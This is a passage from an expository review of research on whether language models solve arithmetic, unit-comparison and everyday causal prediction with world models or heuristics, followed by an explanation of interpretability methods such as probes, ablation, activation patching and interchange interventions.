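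"Heuristic" is too weak a word for some of these neurons. A neuron that fires when the difference between two numbers lies between 150 and 180 depends on an estimate of that difference, which is more than a surface feature of the prompt. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they searched for patterns people can name. Llama 3 represents any number up to 1,000 as one token, so it had little opportunity to learn column addition from its input. The researchers say a model that represents each digit as a separate token might work differently.

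Researchers still disagree about how language models add, and *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides much of the work into algorithmic and heuristic explanations. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a coil that can record both a number's size and its place in a repeating cycle. They propose that the models add by manipulating the two numbers' helices to produce the helix for the sum. Responding to earlier work on such cyclic features, Nikankin and colleagues had already described them as one part of a more complex mechanism.

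*Modular Arithmetic* reports separate groups of neurons for each digit of the result and concludes that models do more than apply heuristics. For 47 + 28, the two accounts are hard to tell apart, because a heuristic that favours answers from 70 to 79 has the same effect as a neuron that favours 7 as the tens digit. They differ for larger numbers, because the neuron would also favour answers from 170 to 179.

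A result from the research company Goodfire is harder to fit into a purely content-based account. *A geometric calculator* describes how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts the result back to February. The same machinery therefore handles months and plain numbers, as one would expect if the model represents addition separately from the things it adds.

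### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) looked for a bag of heuristics in newer models. They asked seven openly available models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, questions like "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Here the larger number belongs to the smaller length, so a model has to use both the number and the unit.

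If the two numbers are $r_1$ and $r_2$, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of their units in metres, the correct answer depends on

$$M = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2)$$

The first quantity is larger than the second if $M$ is positive and smaller if $M$ is negative. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, using base-10 logarithms, the numbers contribute 1.96 and the units contribute −2, so $M$ is −0.04.

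All seven models became less accurate as $M$ approached zero. This drop alone isn't evidence of heuristics, because a model that converted both lengths to metres with a small error would also confuse lengths that are nearly equal.

Sasaki and colleagues therefore tested which cues best predict a model's preference between the two answers. When one 4-billion-parameter model compared metric lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, $M$ explained only 2% of the variation in its preferences. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, together explained 76%. So when the model compares 110 cm with 1.2 m, its answer seems to depend on how it weighs these two cues, and hardly at all on the 10 cm difference.

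They also took the difference between the numbers from one question and the difference between the units from another, put both into the activations for a third, and checked whether the answer changed to match. This worked better than doing the same with the two lengths on a common scale.

These interventions are evidence that the model keeps the two comparisons separate, but the evidence that it uses them crudely comes from the regressions. The expected answer in each intervention test came from the exact sum of the two differences, which is the correct rule, so a model that computed each difference precisely and added them would also pass. Sasaki and colleagues caution that their methods do not uniquely identify the mechanism.

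They also looked at sample outputs from a version of the model that writes out its reasoning. It often converted the units explicitly and correctly, but for easy questions it sometimes wrote only that one quantity was clearly larger.

### People and models in everyday situations

The pattern-matching view should be strongest for everyday causes and effects, which lack the exact rules that a network could have learned for arithmetic or unit conversion. Studdiford and Lupyan tested such cases on 142 people, recruited online in January 2025, and on 46 language models, 42 of them openly available.

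The 433 short scenarios fall into 11 categories. Some categories concern changes in an object's state or position, and others concern directions, either by the compass or relative to someone's body. Some scenarios leave out the outcome and others leave out the cause. Each has two possible answers, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

People were right 71% of the time. Google's Gemma 4 12B, the model whose pattern of answers best matched theirs, scored 61%. Small changes in wording had large effects on people, and often on models too. The table compares people with Gemma 3 27B, another model tested.

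| Scenario | Correct answer | People correct | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup is on the stove. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets... | warmer | 85% | right |
| Soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets... | colder | 31% | wrong |
| Soup is on the... Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder. | table | 95% | wrong |
| Ali is behind a wagon and pushes on it. The wagon... | moves | 100% | right |
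| Ali is in a wagon and pushes on it. The wagon... | doesn't move | 25% | wrong |

Across the 11 categories, each in two versions, the correlation between human accuracy and Gemma 4 12B's preference for the right answer was 0.89. Categories that were hard for people were usually hard for the model too. Gemma's match was the closest of any model, but Studdiford and Lupyan found a similar ordering when they averaged over all 42 open models. Word co-occurrence doesn't fully explain the match, because models' preferences still predicted human accuracy after the researchers accounted for the frequency of three-word sequences and for how surprising the text was to GPT-2, an older and much smaller model.

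They also wrote 96 scenarios from six templates, changing only a noun within each template. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. The correlation with Gemma 4 12B was lower for these scenarios, at 0.40.

People who say the stew gets warmer when Ali turns on a stove near it may not be ignoring the causal structure. Ali probably means to heat the stew, and a causal model that included this intention would also predict that it gets warmer. Studdiford and Lupyan grant that the scenarios are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked only for the more likely answer. Other errors are harder to explain by intentions. People were twice as likely to say the table got wet when an empty teapot was knocked over as when an empty jar was. An empty teapot can't spill, whatever anyone intends, so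 the association between teapots and tea is a better explanation.

The compass questions support the theory less clearly. If paintings evoke rooms and cities evoke landscapes, compass directions should be harder for paintings than for cities, and left and right should be easier. People did score lower on compass questions about nearby things (58%) than about distant ones (64%). But they also scored lower on questions about left, right, front and behind when the thing was nearby (67% against 75%). Studdiford and Lupyan describe this second difference the other way round in their discussion. Based on their averages, distant things seem to have made both kinds of question easier.

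### Removing parts of the model

Similar errors don't prove a similar mechanism, so Studdiford and Lupyan examined the models' attention heads, which they also call neurons. For each scenario, they wrote three versions that changed the relation, such as replacing "north of" with "south of", and therefore changed the right answer. They wrote three more that changed only the content, such as replacing the painting with a mountain, and left the right answer the same.

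They estimated how much the model's preference would change if a head's activations came from one of these altered versions. A head was "abstraction-sensitive" if activations from the version with a changed relation had more effect, and "content-sensitive" if activations from the version with changed content did. Gemma 4 12B had both kinds of head.

The activations of the content-sensitive heads predicted human accuracy better than those of the abstraction-sensitive heads. The researchers then turned off growing numbers of heads of each kind. In their regression, the model's correlation with people was about 0.20 lower with content-sensitive heads turned off than with abstraction-sensitive heads turned off, and about 0.21 lower than with random heads turned off. Turning off abstraction-sensitive heads did less damage than turning off random ones. The same order held on average across 15 models.

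Two features of the design make this result less striking. First, the random heads were not matched by layer. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where turning off a head disturbs more of the later processing. Second, the result is partly guaranteed because the scenarios within each template differ only in a noun. Only the noun can make a model's answers vary in step with people's, so turning off the heads that carry information about it is bound to weaken the match.

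### Being right and being wrong like people

The attention heads that make a model err like people aren't necessarily the ones that make it answer correctly. For example, a model's preference for the right answer could be the sum of two parts. A rule adds 3 on every question, and the content adds 4, 0 or −4 depending on the kind of question, with higher values where people are more accurate. The model gets the first two kinds right and the third wrong. Without the content part, it would get all three right but no longer resemble people at all. Without the rule, it would resemble people as much as before, but it would get only the first kind right and have no preference on the second.

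Studdiford and Lupyan also measured how much each removal reduced the model's preference for right answers. Removing content-sensitive heads did less harm than removing random heads in Gemma 4 12B, although it greatly weakened the match with people, but it did more harm on average over the 15 models. In both cases, removing abstraction-sensitive heads did the least harm, which supports the pattern-matching view. But the Gemma result shows that the heads behind human-like errors can differ from the heads that matter most for preferring right answers.

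A second objection relies on the distinction between *competence*, what a system's knowledge allows it to do, and *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. A good accountant can add a column of figures wrongly, and a person or a network could likewise have a sound causal model and apply it unevenly. Studdiford and Lupyan raise this objection themselves, along with its converse, that content-sensitive parts could together produce behaviour that looks perfectly abstract.

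They reply that lapses should be sporadic, whereas these errors are consistent and predictable. When people in a second group were retested later in the session on the questions they had got wrong, their scores on the two occasions were moderately correlated (0.60), and some gave reasons for their wrong answers. This makes inattention an unlikely explanation. But the soup scenarios suggest that a question's wording can also produce consistent errors. Nearly everyone chose the table when told that the soup got colder, so most people evidently know that a stove doesn't warm soup on a table. This is expected on the pattern-matching view, because different wording cues different knowledge. A defender of causal models would say that people had the knowledge all along and the wording kept them from using it.

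Studdiford and Lupyan's claim is about what people and language models mostly use for everyday predictions. They don't claim that either lacks abstract causal models, and they point out that a person who says the painting is now south of Ali can step back and see the mistake.

The most accurate models Studdiford and Lupyan tested are the hardest to explain with their account. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 87%, compared with 71% for people, and both resembled people less because they avoided many human errors. Studdiford and Lupyan say they can't draw strong conclusions because they could not inspect these models internally. They suggest that further training may have taught the models abstractions better suited to the task, without making their representations more abstract overall. This is possible, but their experiments didn't test it.

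DeepSeek-R1 also writes out its reasoning before answering, and it wrote more on the questions that people found hard. This held after Studdiford and Lupyan accounted for the type of question and for another model's preferences. Written reasoning could help R1 as pen and paper help people with tasks that pattern matching can't solve. Part of R1's advantage would then come from the written steps, and its activations could still work much like those of the weaker models. Studdiford and Lupyan measured only the length of the reasoning, so they can't say whether R1 would lose its lead if it didn't write its reasoning out.

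## The case that one system uses both

A third view is that it is normal for AI systems to mix pattern matching with explicit steps when they make predictions, as DeepSeek-R1 may do. Training rewards a network for accurate predictions regardless of how it makes them, so a network can learn several mechanisms, run them at the same time and rely on different ones for different tasks. On this view, the question of whether a network has a causal model or matches patterns is badly posed.

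*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, ranging from verbatim memory to general algorithms, with little central control. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 uses at least two pathways to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Words like "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of sports in general, while the name raises the score of basketball.

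Neel Nanda and colleagues found two mechanisms for the same task in a small network. The network learned addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap round after 112 like hours on a clock, so 55 + 71 gives 13. At first it memorised the training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it got nearly all the new ones right by a general method that treats numbers as rotations around a circle. At various points in training, the researchers turned off the parts that carried out this method and, separately, everything else. They found that the general method had formed while the network still held its memorised answers, and that accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect only as those answers disappeared.

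Merullo and colleagues found a similar division in language models. They sorted weights by how much changing them raises the model's average error over many inputs. Removing the weights with little effect on this average suppressed verbatim recitation and factual recall, but largely spared logical reasoning and answering questions about a supplied text. The general mechanisms in these examples handle arithmetic and logic, so the results show that different mechanisms can coexist, but not that a language model combines patterns with a causal model.

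### Having a model and using it

If a network can contain several mechanisms, researchers need to test separately whether it has a world model and whether a prediction uses that model. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), both propose formal definitions of a world model.

In the second of these papers, a process $\alpha$, such as a camera or people writing reviews, turns a state of the world $w$ into an input. The network's first layers, $f_1$, turn the input into activations. The activations contain a world model if a simple map $g$, such as a linear probe, can turn them into a simplified description of the world, $\varphi_1(w)$:

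$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi_1(w)$$

As with the Othello probes, a more powerful map might work out the description by itself. The world model also counts as *learned* only if no equally simple map could read the same description from the raw input. In Othello, the list of moves directly shows which squares are occupied, so finding this in the activations proves little. Who owns each piece is not directly visible in the list, because later moves can flip pieces.

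To count as used, the model must also determine some aspect of the output. If $f_2$ is the rest of the network and $h$ picks out that aspect, there must be a function $\varphi_2$ such that, for any activations $z$,

$$h(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z))$$

Kenneth Li and colleagues give the example of a 2017 network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Fixing it at 0 made the network write negative text, and fixing it at 1 made it write positive text, although the neuron alone didn't determine the next character. Li and colleagues call such an internal model "causal" because it affects the network's output, whether or not it represents causes.

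Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, draws similar criteria from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A *structural correspondence* matches internal states to things in the world so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. These correspondences are too common to prove much. For example, the neurons in a brain may differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to mirror something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. A system *exploits* a correspondence only if its processing is sensitive to the internal relations and its success depends on how well those relations match the world.

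Suppose a railway serves towns A, B, C and D, which lie 0, 10, 20 and 40 km along the line, and charges £0.20 per km. A neural network that predicts fares represents the towns by the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 4. The gaps between the numbers are proportional to the distances, so the structural correspondence is perfect. But the later layers don't use these numbers and instead look up each fare in a list stored elsewhere in the network. If we change D's number from 4 to 3, the predicted fare from A to D stays at £8, so the representation meets the first criterion but not the second.

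A second network uses the numbers, predicting £2 for each unit of the gap between them. Its number for D is slightly wrong, at 3.6, so it predicts £7.20. D is 40 km from A by rail but only 30 km in a straight line. Changing the number to 4, to match the rail distance, gives the correct £8, while changing it to 3, to match the straight-line distance, gives £6. The network's accuracy therefore depends on its numbers matching distances along the track.

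Williams proposes this kind of test for language models. Researchers would adjust a model's activations to match either the world or the statistics of text, and see which adjustment improves performance more. Countries like Australia could help distinguish the two, because text may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra.

The test depends on what counts as success. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people kept writing "Warsaw", "Warsaw" would be a false answer but a good next-token prediction. Williams argues that a model's training history determines which standard applies. A model trained only on text succeeds by giving probable continuations, but further training on human ratings can make truth part of its task.

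A 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues provides partial evidence. When they pushed two language models' activations away from a city's real coordinates, the models got worse at naming its country. Williams points out that they scored the models on whether their answers were true, although the models had trained only on text, and that they didn't test a correspondence with word statistics for comparison.

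Beckmann and Queloz are more interested in what a representation lets a model do, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of the same thing. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects such features into facts and can update them, as Othello-GPT does with its board.
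- *Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a compact method, as in the network that learned modular addition.

A model can reach the top tier on one task and rely on memory for another. Kenneth Li and colleagues likewise allow for a *local* world model, which works only for some inputs. They suspect that researchers can hope to find no more than this in a general-purpose system.

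### Walks on a grid and a ring

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) looked for two mechanisms behind a single prediction. They adapted a task from *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers arrange 16 unrelated nouns on a 4×4 grid or around a ring, walk at random from neighbour to neighbour and list the words they pass. Llama 3.1 8B is given the list, but not the grid or ring, and predicts the next word, which should be a neighbour of the last one.

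The model might infer the layout, or it might use *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. If "sand" followed "apple" earlier in the list, these heads make "sand" more likely when "apple" comes up again. This produces valid neighbours without any representation of the layout. According to Kowalyshyn and colleagues, Arditi argued in a March 2026 post that induction heads fully explain the model's success.

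Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed walks on the two layouts in varying proportions. The model needed less text to learn the ring, which has 16 connections, than the grid, which has 24. The researchers interpret this as a preference for simpler structures, which they say copying would not produce. But copying might produce the same result, because a random walk on a ring keeps returning to the same few words.

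They also plotted the activations for each word. When half the text came from each layout, the grid and the ring appeared in sets of directions at right angles to each other, whereas the researchers would expect copying to blend the two. However, by their numerical measure, the ring's fit got worse with more text. The measure, on which lower values mean a better fit, rose from 0.785 with little text to 0.828 with 1,400 tokens.

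To test whether the model uses this information, they made 200 pairs of prompts, each with one grid prompt and one ring prompt ending in the same word. They copied the activations at the last word of the grid prompt into the run on the ring prompt. On a scale where 0 is the ring prompt's original preference and 1 is the grid prompt's, the result was 0.60 at layer 16 and 0.99 at layer 30. The result at layer 30 is unsurprising because Llama has only 32 layers, and activations that close to the output contain most of the answer however the model reached it.

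The copied activations also favoured grid neighbours whose connection to the last word had never appeared in the ring prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence against copying. But those connections could have appeared in the grid prompt, where induction heads could have copied them before the researchers moved the activations.

Their other intervention is more convincing. They calculated the average difference between grid and ring activations from 1,000 prompts of each kind, multiplied it by five and added it to the activations for new ring prompts. This moved the model's preference 45% of the way towards the grid. A random change of the same size moved it 2% of the way, and a difference calculated from shuffled labels had almost no effect. A single change would probably not work across 500 prompts if the model stored only individual word pairs.

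The same change did much less to favour particular neighbours that the prompt had not shown, which suggests that local transitions still matter. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model combines copying with a representation of the layout. This is plausible, but their evidence is stronger for the layout than for copying, since they didn't turn off the induction heads.

### Two ways to track a shuffle

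In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied a task in which a shortcut can be part of a correct solution. They trained language models on a million sequences, each with 100 shuffles of three or five objects. After each shuffle, the model had to give the objects' current order.

Most of the models learned one of two methods. One, the *associative algorithm*, combines neighbouring shuffles into one, then combines the results in the same way. Each layer doubles the number of shuffles covered, so seven layers can cover up to 128. The model gets the final order without replaying the shuffles one by one.

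The *parity-associative algorithm* starts with a shortcut that rules out half the possible orders. Any shuffle can be made from swaps of two objects, and its *parity* is whether that takes an odd or even number of swaps. If the objects start as ABC and 37 of the 100 shuffles are odd, the final order must be odd too, which leaves only BAC, ACB and CBA. A model can find the parity by counting odd shuffles, without tracking where any object is. It then uses a version of the associative method to choose among the remaining orders.

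Belinda Li and colleagues identified the methods by using probes and by copying activations between runs. They caution that their results match what each algorithm would produce but do not prove that a model carries it out exactly.

Both kinds of model were accurate on sequences up to about the length of those in training, then got worse quickly on longer ones. Models that used parity generally failed sooner, though they still got the parity right at lengths where they had begun to get the order wrong. The parity shortcut was more reliable than the rest of their method, but models that learned it ended up with a weaker way of working out the rest.

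### A prediction that could fail

The obvious objection to the mixed view is that it can explain any result. Its proponents can attribute a model's success on an unfamiliar problem to its world model, and a failure to a heuristic. Because the view fits both results equally well, we can't use it to predict whether the model will solve the next problem.

Defenders can reply that the view becomes testable once they say which mechanism will dominate under which conditions. They must describe the mechanisms separately, choose a condition to vary and say in advance what result would count against the view. For the shuffling task, they might predict that a model will learn to use parity if it is trained on parity first. The prediction would fail if models trained this way were no more likely than others to use parity.

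Belinda Li and colleagues ran this experiment. They also tried other kinds of earlier training, with these results:

| Training before the shuffling task | Method the models learned |
|---|---|
| None | GPT-2: about evenly split; Pythia: mostly parity-associative |
| Ordinary text | GPT-2: about evenly split; Pythia: mostly associative |
| Predicting parity | Parity-associative |
| Artificial documents with topics | Always associative |
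| Random sequences | Same proportions as without it |

Pythia models that had trained on ordinary text tended to learn the associative algorithm, but even these models learned a different one when they practised parity. Model size made little difference, while the order of the training data could change which algorithm a model learned. In these experiments, the researchers identified the algorithm early in training from how accuracy fell on longer sequences, a sign they had already linked to the models' internal workings.

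This tests the mixed view, but it concerns which method a network learns, not which mechanism determines its output on a particular question when it has learned both. Nanda and colleagues have suggested an answer for Othello-GPT, which seems to rely less on its board representation in the last moves of a game. They think simple heuristics take less computation as the board fills up. They proposed this explanation after making the observation, but it implies that heuristics should also take over earlier in the game whenever few options are left.

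The walks on the grid and ring allow a similar prediction. A model might rely on copying after a short walk, when it has seen too little to infer the layout, and on the layout after a long one. To test this, researchers could remove one connection from every walk, in both directions. Copying alone would never favour the missing neighbour, but a model that had inferred the grid should begin to favour it as the walk gets longer. Studying several world-modelling capacities separately in the Manhattan taxi network, as one proposal suggests, would also allow more specific predictions than saying that the network uses both.

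## How probes and interventions test what a prediction uses

A network that has learned both a model of a situation and a shortcut can reach the same answer with either. To find out which it used, researchers record its activations, change some of them and see what happens to the answer. The simplest methods show only that the activations contain some information, while stronger ones test whether the network uses it the way a particular causal model would.

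### Training a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network that forecasts storms represents air pressure. They run it on thousands of weather records for which they know the pressure. The network's weights stay fixed. For each record, they save the activations $h$ at one layer and pair them with the right label, "low" or "high". A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and turns the sums into probabilities:

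$$P(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Softmax turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights $A$ and the offsets $b$ until the probe gives the right labels high probabilities. The researchers then test the probe on new records. If it does much better than guessing, the activations contain information about pressure.

However, a powerful probe may itself compute some of the information it is meant to detect, as Mitchell suspected in the Othello study. If the activations preserve the whole input, such a probe can learn any task from them with enough training data.

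Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For comparison, they made up a *control task* in which each word had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because the tags follow no rule, a probe has to memorise each word's tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

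A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since it did almost as well on random tags. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 neurons raised its selectivity to 16.6 and hardly changed its accuracy on the real tags.

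Control tasks also affect comparisons between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but they were more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do slightly better on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

A control task has to preserve the shortcut that a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Copies from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. The researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls.

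Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. The small gap made the probe look unselective, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Interpreting the result this way requires assuming that activations cannot contain random labels, so any success on them must be due to the probe. That assumption may be wrong.

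Even a highly selective probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations really encode a property. But in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues built a small network in which a probe detects information that has no effect on the output.

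### Removing and replacing activations

*Ablation* means turning off part of a network to see how its predictions change, as Nikankin and colleagues did with their arithmetic neurons. In *zero ablation*, researchers set the part's output to zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reports that Michel and colleagues zeroed each of the 144 attention heads in the language model BERT in 2019 and found that most contributed little.

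If removing part of a model makes its predictions worse, that part probably matters, but the method of removal may have caused some of the damage. Suppose one neuron's value is the air pressure in millibars, usually between 980 and 1,040. Setting it to zero gives the later layers a pressure that never occurred in training, and they may produce nonsense for that reason alone. *Mean ablation* reduces this problem by setting the neuron to its average, perhaps 1,013. It can still create unusual combinations, such as average pressure with a barometer needle at its lowest point.

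A part of the network may still matter even if removing it doesn't make the predictions worse. Suppose two attention heads both carry the pressure and the later layers need only one of them. Removing either head alone leaves the forecast unchanged, but removing both ruins it. Researchers who test one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Kadem and Zheng add that later parts of a network can also compensate for a missing head.

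*Activation patching*, which several of the earlier studies used, copies activations from one run into another. It lets researchers predict which way the output should move. For example, they could copy the pressure activations from a stormy day into the run for a fine day. If the forecast chance of a storm rises, those activations are enough to change the forecast. They could also copy the fine day's pressure activations into the stormy day's run. If the chance falls, the original forecast depended on the activations that were replaced.

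Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recommend testing in both directions, because an activation can be enough to change the output without being necessary for it, as another pathway might do the same job. They also warn that adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations can let researchers control a model's behaviour, but the change may mix several concepts or work through a route the model doesn't normally use. This warning applies to the experiment in which Kowalyshyn and colleagues pushed Llama's predictions from a ring towards a grid.

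### Swapping an intermediate result

Patching can show that an activation matters without showing what it represents. To test what it represents, researchers need to predict the exact output after changing it. Geiger and colleagues get this prediction from a candidate causal model of the network's calculation. They match each variable in the model with a location in the network, make the same change in both, and compare the results.

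Suppose a network adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. The candidate model first computes S = X + Y and then S + Z. For the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the answer is 6. For (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the answer is 15.

If we run the candidate on (1, 2, 3) but set S to 9, it gives 9 + 3 = 12. We then run the network on (4, 5, 6), save the activations at the location that we think stores S, and insert them at the same location in the run on (1, 2, 3). If the network stores S there and uses it to compute the output, the output should change from 6 to 12. This swap is called an *interchange intervention*.

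In general, the candidate $C$ and the network $N$ should agree for any two inputs $a = (x, y, z)$ and $a' = (x', y', z')$:

$$N^{L \leftarrow a'}(a) = C^{S \leftarrow a'}(a) = x' + y' + z$$

Here, $L \leftarrow a'$ means that the location $L$ gets the activations it had for the input $a'$, and $S \leftarrow a'$ means that the variable $S$ gets the value it had for $a'$.

If the swap doesn't give 12, the result can suggest what the location stores instead:

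| What the swapped location stores | Output for (1, 2, 3) after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 |
| X alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| X + Y | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| X + Y + Z | 15 |

An output of 9 would be ambiguous, because swapping only Y or only Z also gives 9, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the candidate's.

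If the two match for every variable and every pair, the candidate is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that interventions on the candidate have effects that match those of the corresponding interventions on the network. The candidate can be much simpler than the network, since one variable may correspond to thousands of neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the general theory, compares this to studying the weather or an economy, where a few large-scale variables summarise many small ones.

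If the output is 12 after the swap, the network is still using the original Z of 3. Whatever the location contains about Z therefore doesn't affect the answer, even if a probe can read Z from it. Interchange interventions add to probing by testing whether the network uses the information a probe finds.

Passing the test doesn't show that the network has already added X and Y at that location. If the location stored 4 and 5 separately, copying both would also give 12. To check, we could look for a smaller part of the location that changes only X when swapped. If there is one, the location still stores the two numbers separately.

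Geiger and colleagues applied the method to pairs of sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". A network had to classify whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The candidate causal models first computed how matching phrases were related and then used those relations to compare the whole sentences. A network based on BERT was right 88% of the time on a difficult test and partly matched the candidate models. An older type of network was right 46% of the time and did not match them at all.

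### Finding where the network stores the sum

In the example above, we assumed that we knew where to look for S. A real network may spread S over several neurons that also carry other information. Suppose two neurons have the values

$$h_1 = 0.6S - 0.8Z \qquad h_2 = 0.8S + 0.6Z$$

and later layers use both to compute S + Z. The neurons' values are (−0.6, 4.2) for the input (1, 2, 3) and (0.6, 10.8) for (4, 5, 6). Copying only the first neuron from the second run into the first gives an output of 5.76. Copying only the second gives 15.24, and copying both gives 15. No choice of neurons gives 12.

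But S is encoded along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The activations' component along this direction is 3 in the first run and 9 in the second. To raise S by 6, we add 6 × (0.6, 0.8) to the first run's activations, which gives (3, 9). The later layers then compute with S = 9 and Z = 3 and output 12.

*Distributed alignment search* learns such directions from examples. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) is the original paper on the method. As Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, write it, the swap is

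$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\, r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\, r_{\text{source}}$$

where each row of $Q$ is a direction of length 1, at right angles to the others. The first term keeps the original activations except along those directions, and the second fills in the missing part from the other run. During training, the search makes many swaps, compares the network's outputs with the candidate's predictions and adjusts $Q$ to reduce the errors. The network itself doesn't change. Researchers then measure the accuracy of the swaps on new pairs of inputs.

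In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) used this search on the 12-layer language model GPT-2 small, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 (X, Y and Z) perfectly. In the first four layers, they could swap X, Y or Z separately. By layer 11, they could swap only the complete sum. In the layers between, X + Y matched better than Y + Z or X + Z, but imperfectly. This order makes sense because GPT-2 can use X while processing Y, but can't yet use Z.

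One candidate, whose only internal variable was the complete sum X + Y + Z, passed perfectly at every layer. This result means little, because after a swap the candidate predicts the other input's answer. A network would pass even if it had not added anything yet, as long as the swap copied all three numbers.

Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. GPT-2 might already have added X and Y for one input but still keep them separate for another. They therefore built combined models that choose a candidate for each input and leave some inputs unexplained. Explaining more inputs made the matches less accurate, but the combined models did better than single candidates at every level of accuracy.

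Researchers can use combined models to test whether a network uses several mechanisms if they specify in advance which mechanism it will use for new inputs.

### When a perfect match proves nothing

Distributed alignment search usually looks for variables along straight directions in the activations. Some networks store information in more complicated ways, which *non-linear* maps between the network and the candidate can capture. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without limits on these maps, any candidate that solves a task can match any network that solves it.

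The proof's main conditions are that each layer preserves all the information in the input and that each possible output has some activations that produce it. A powerful enough map can then, in effect, identify the inputs from the activations, compute the candidate's output, and insert activations that produce it. For the addition network, one such map could support the candidate that starts with X + Y, and another could support a candidate that first computes X − Y and then adds 2Y + Z. Both candidates always give the right sum, but they describe different calculations.

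Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The candidate first checks which of the two people is the giver and then names the other. Only the two larger models in the main comparison learned the task, but a flexible map could match the candidate to models of every size. It even matched the candidate perfectly to models with random weights, which had learned nothing, so the match must have come from the map.

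Two of their results suggest how to avoid such false matches. The linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. The flexible map failed when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. Researchers can therefore check whether a match also appears in an untrained network and whether it holds for new inputs. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has found a principled way to do that.

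Several explanations may still pass the same tests. Sutter and colleagues cite 2025 work by Méloux and colleagues, which found that many algorithms could match a single network. A successful test therefore supports a group of explanations until someone finds a further test for which they predict different results.

Joshi and colleagues respond to these problems by asking researchers to match each claim to the level of evidence behind it. They apply Pearl's three levels to the inside of a network:

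- A probe gives evidence of *association*. It can show that pressure is readable from a layer.
- Ablation and patching give evidence about *interventions*. They can show that changing a layer changes the forecasts on average, for the inputs tested.
- A claim about why the network made one particular forecast is *counterfactual*. It says what the network would have predicted for the same input if some activation had been different.

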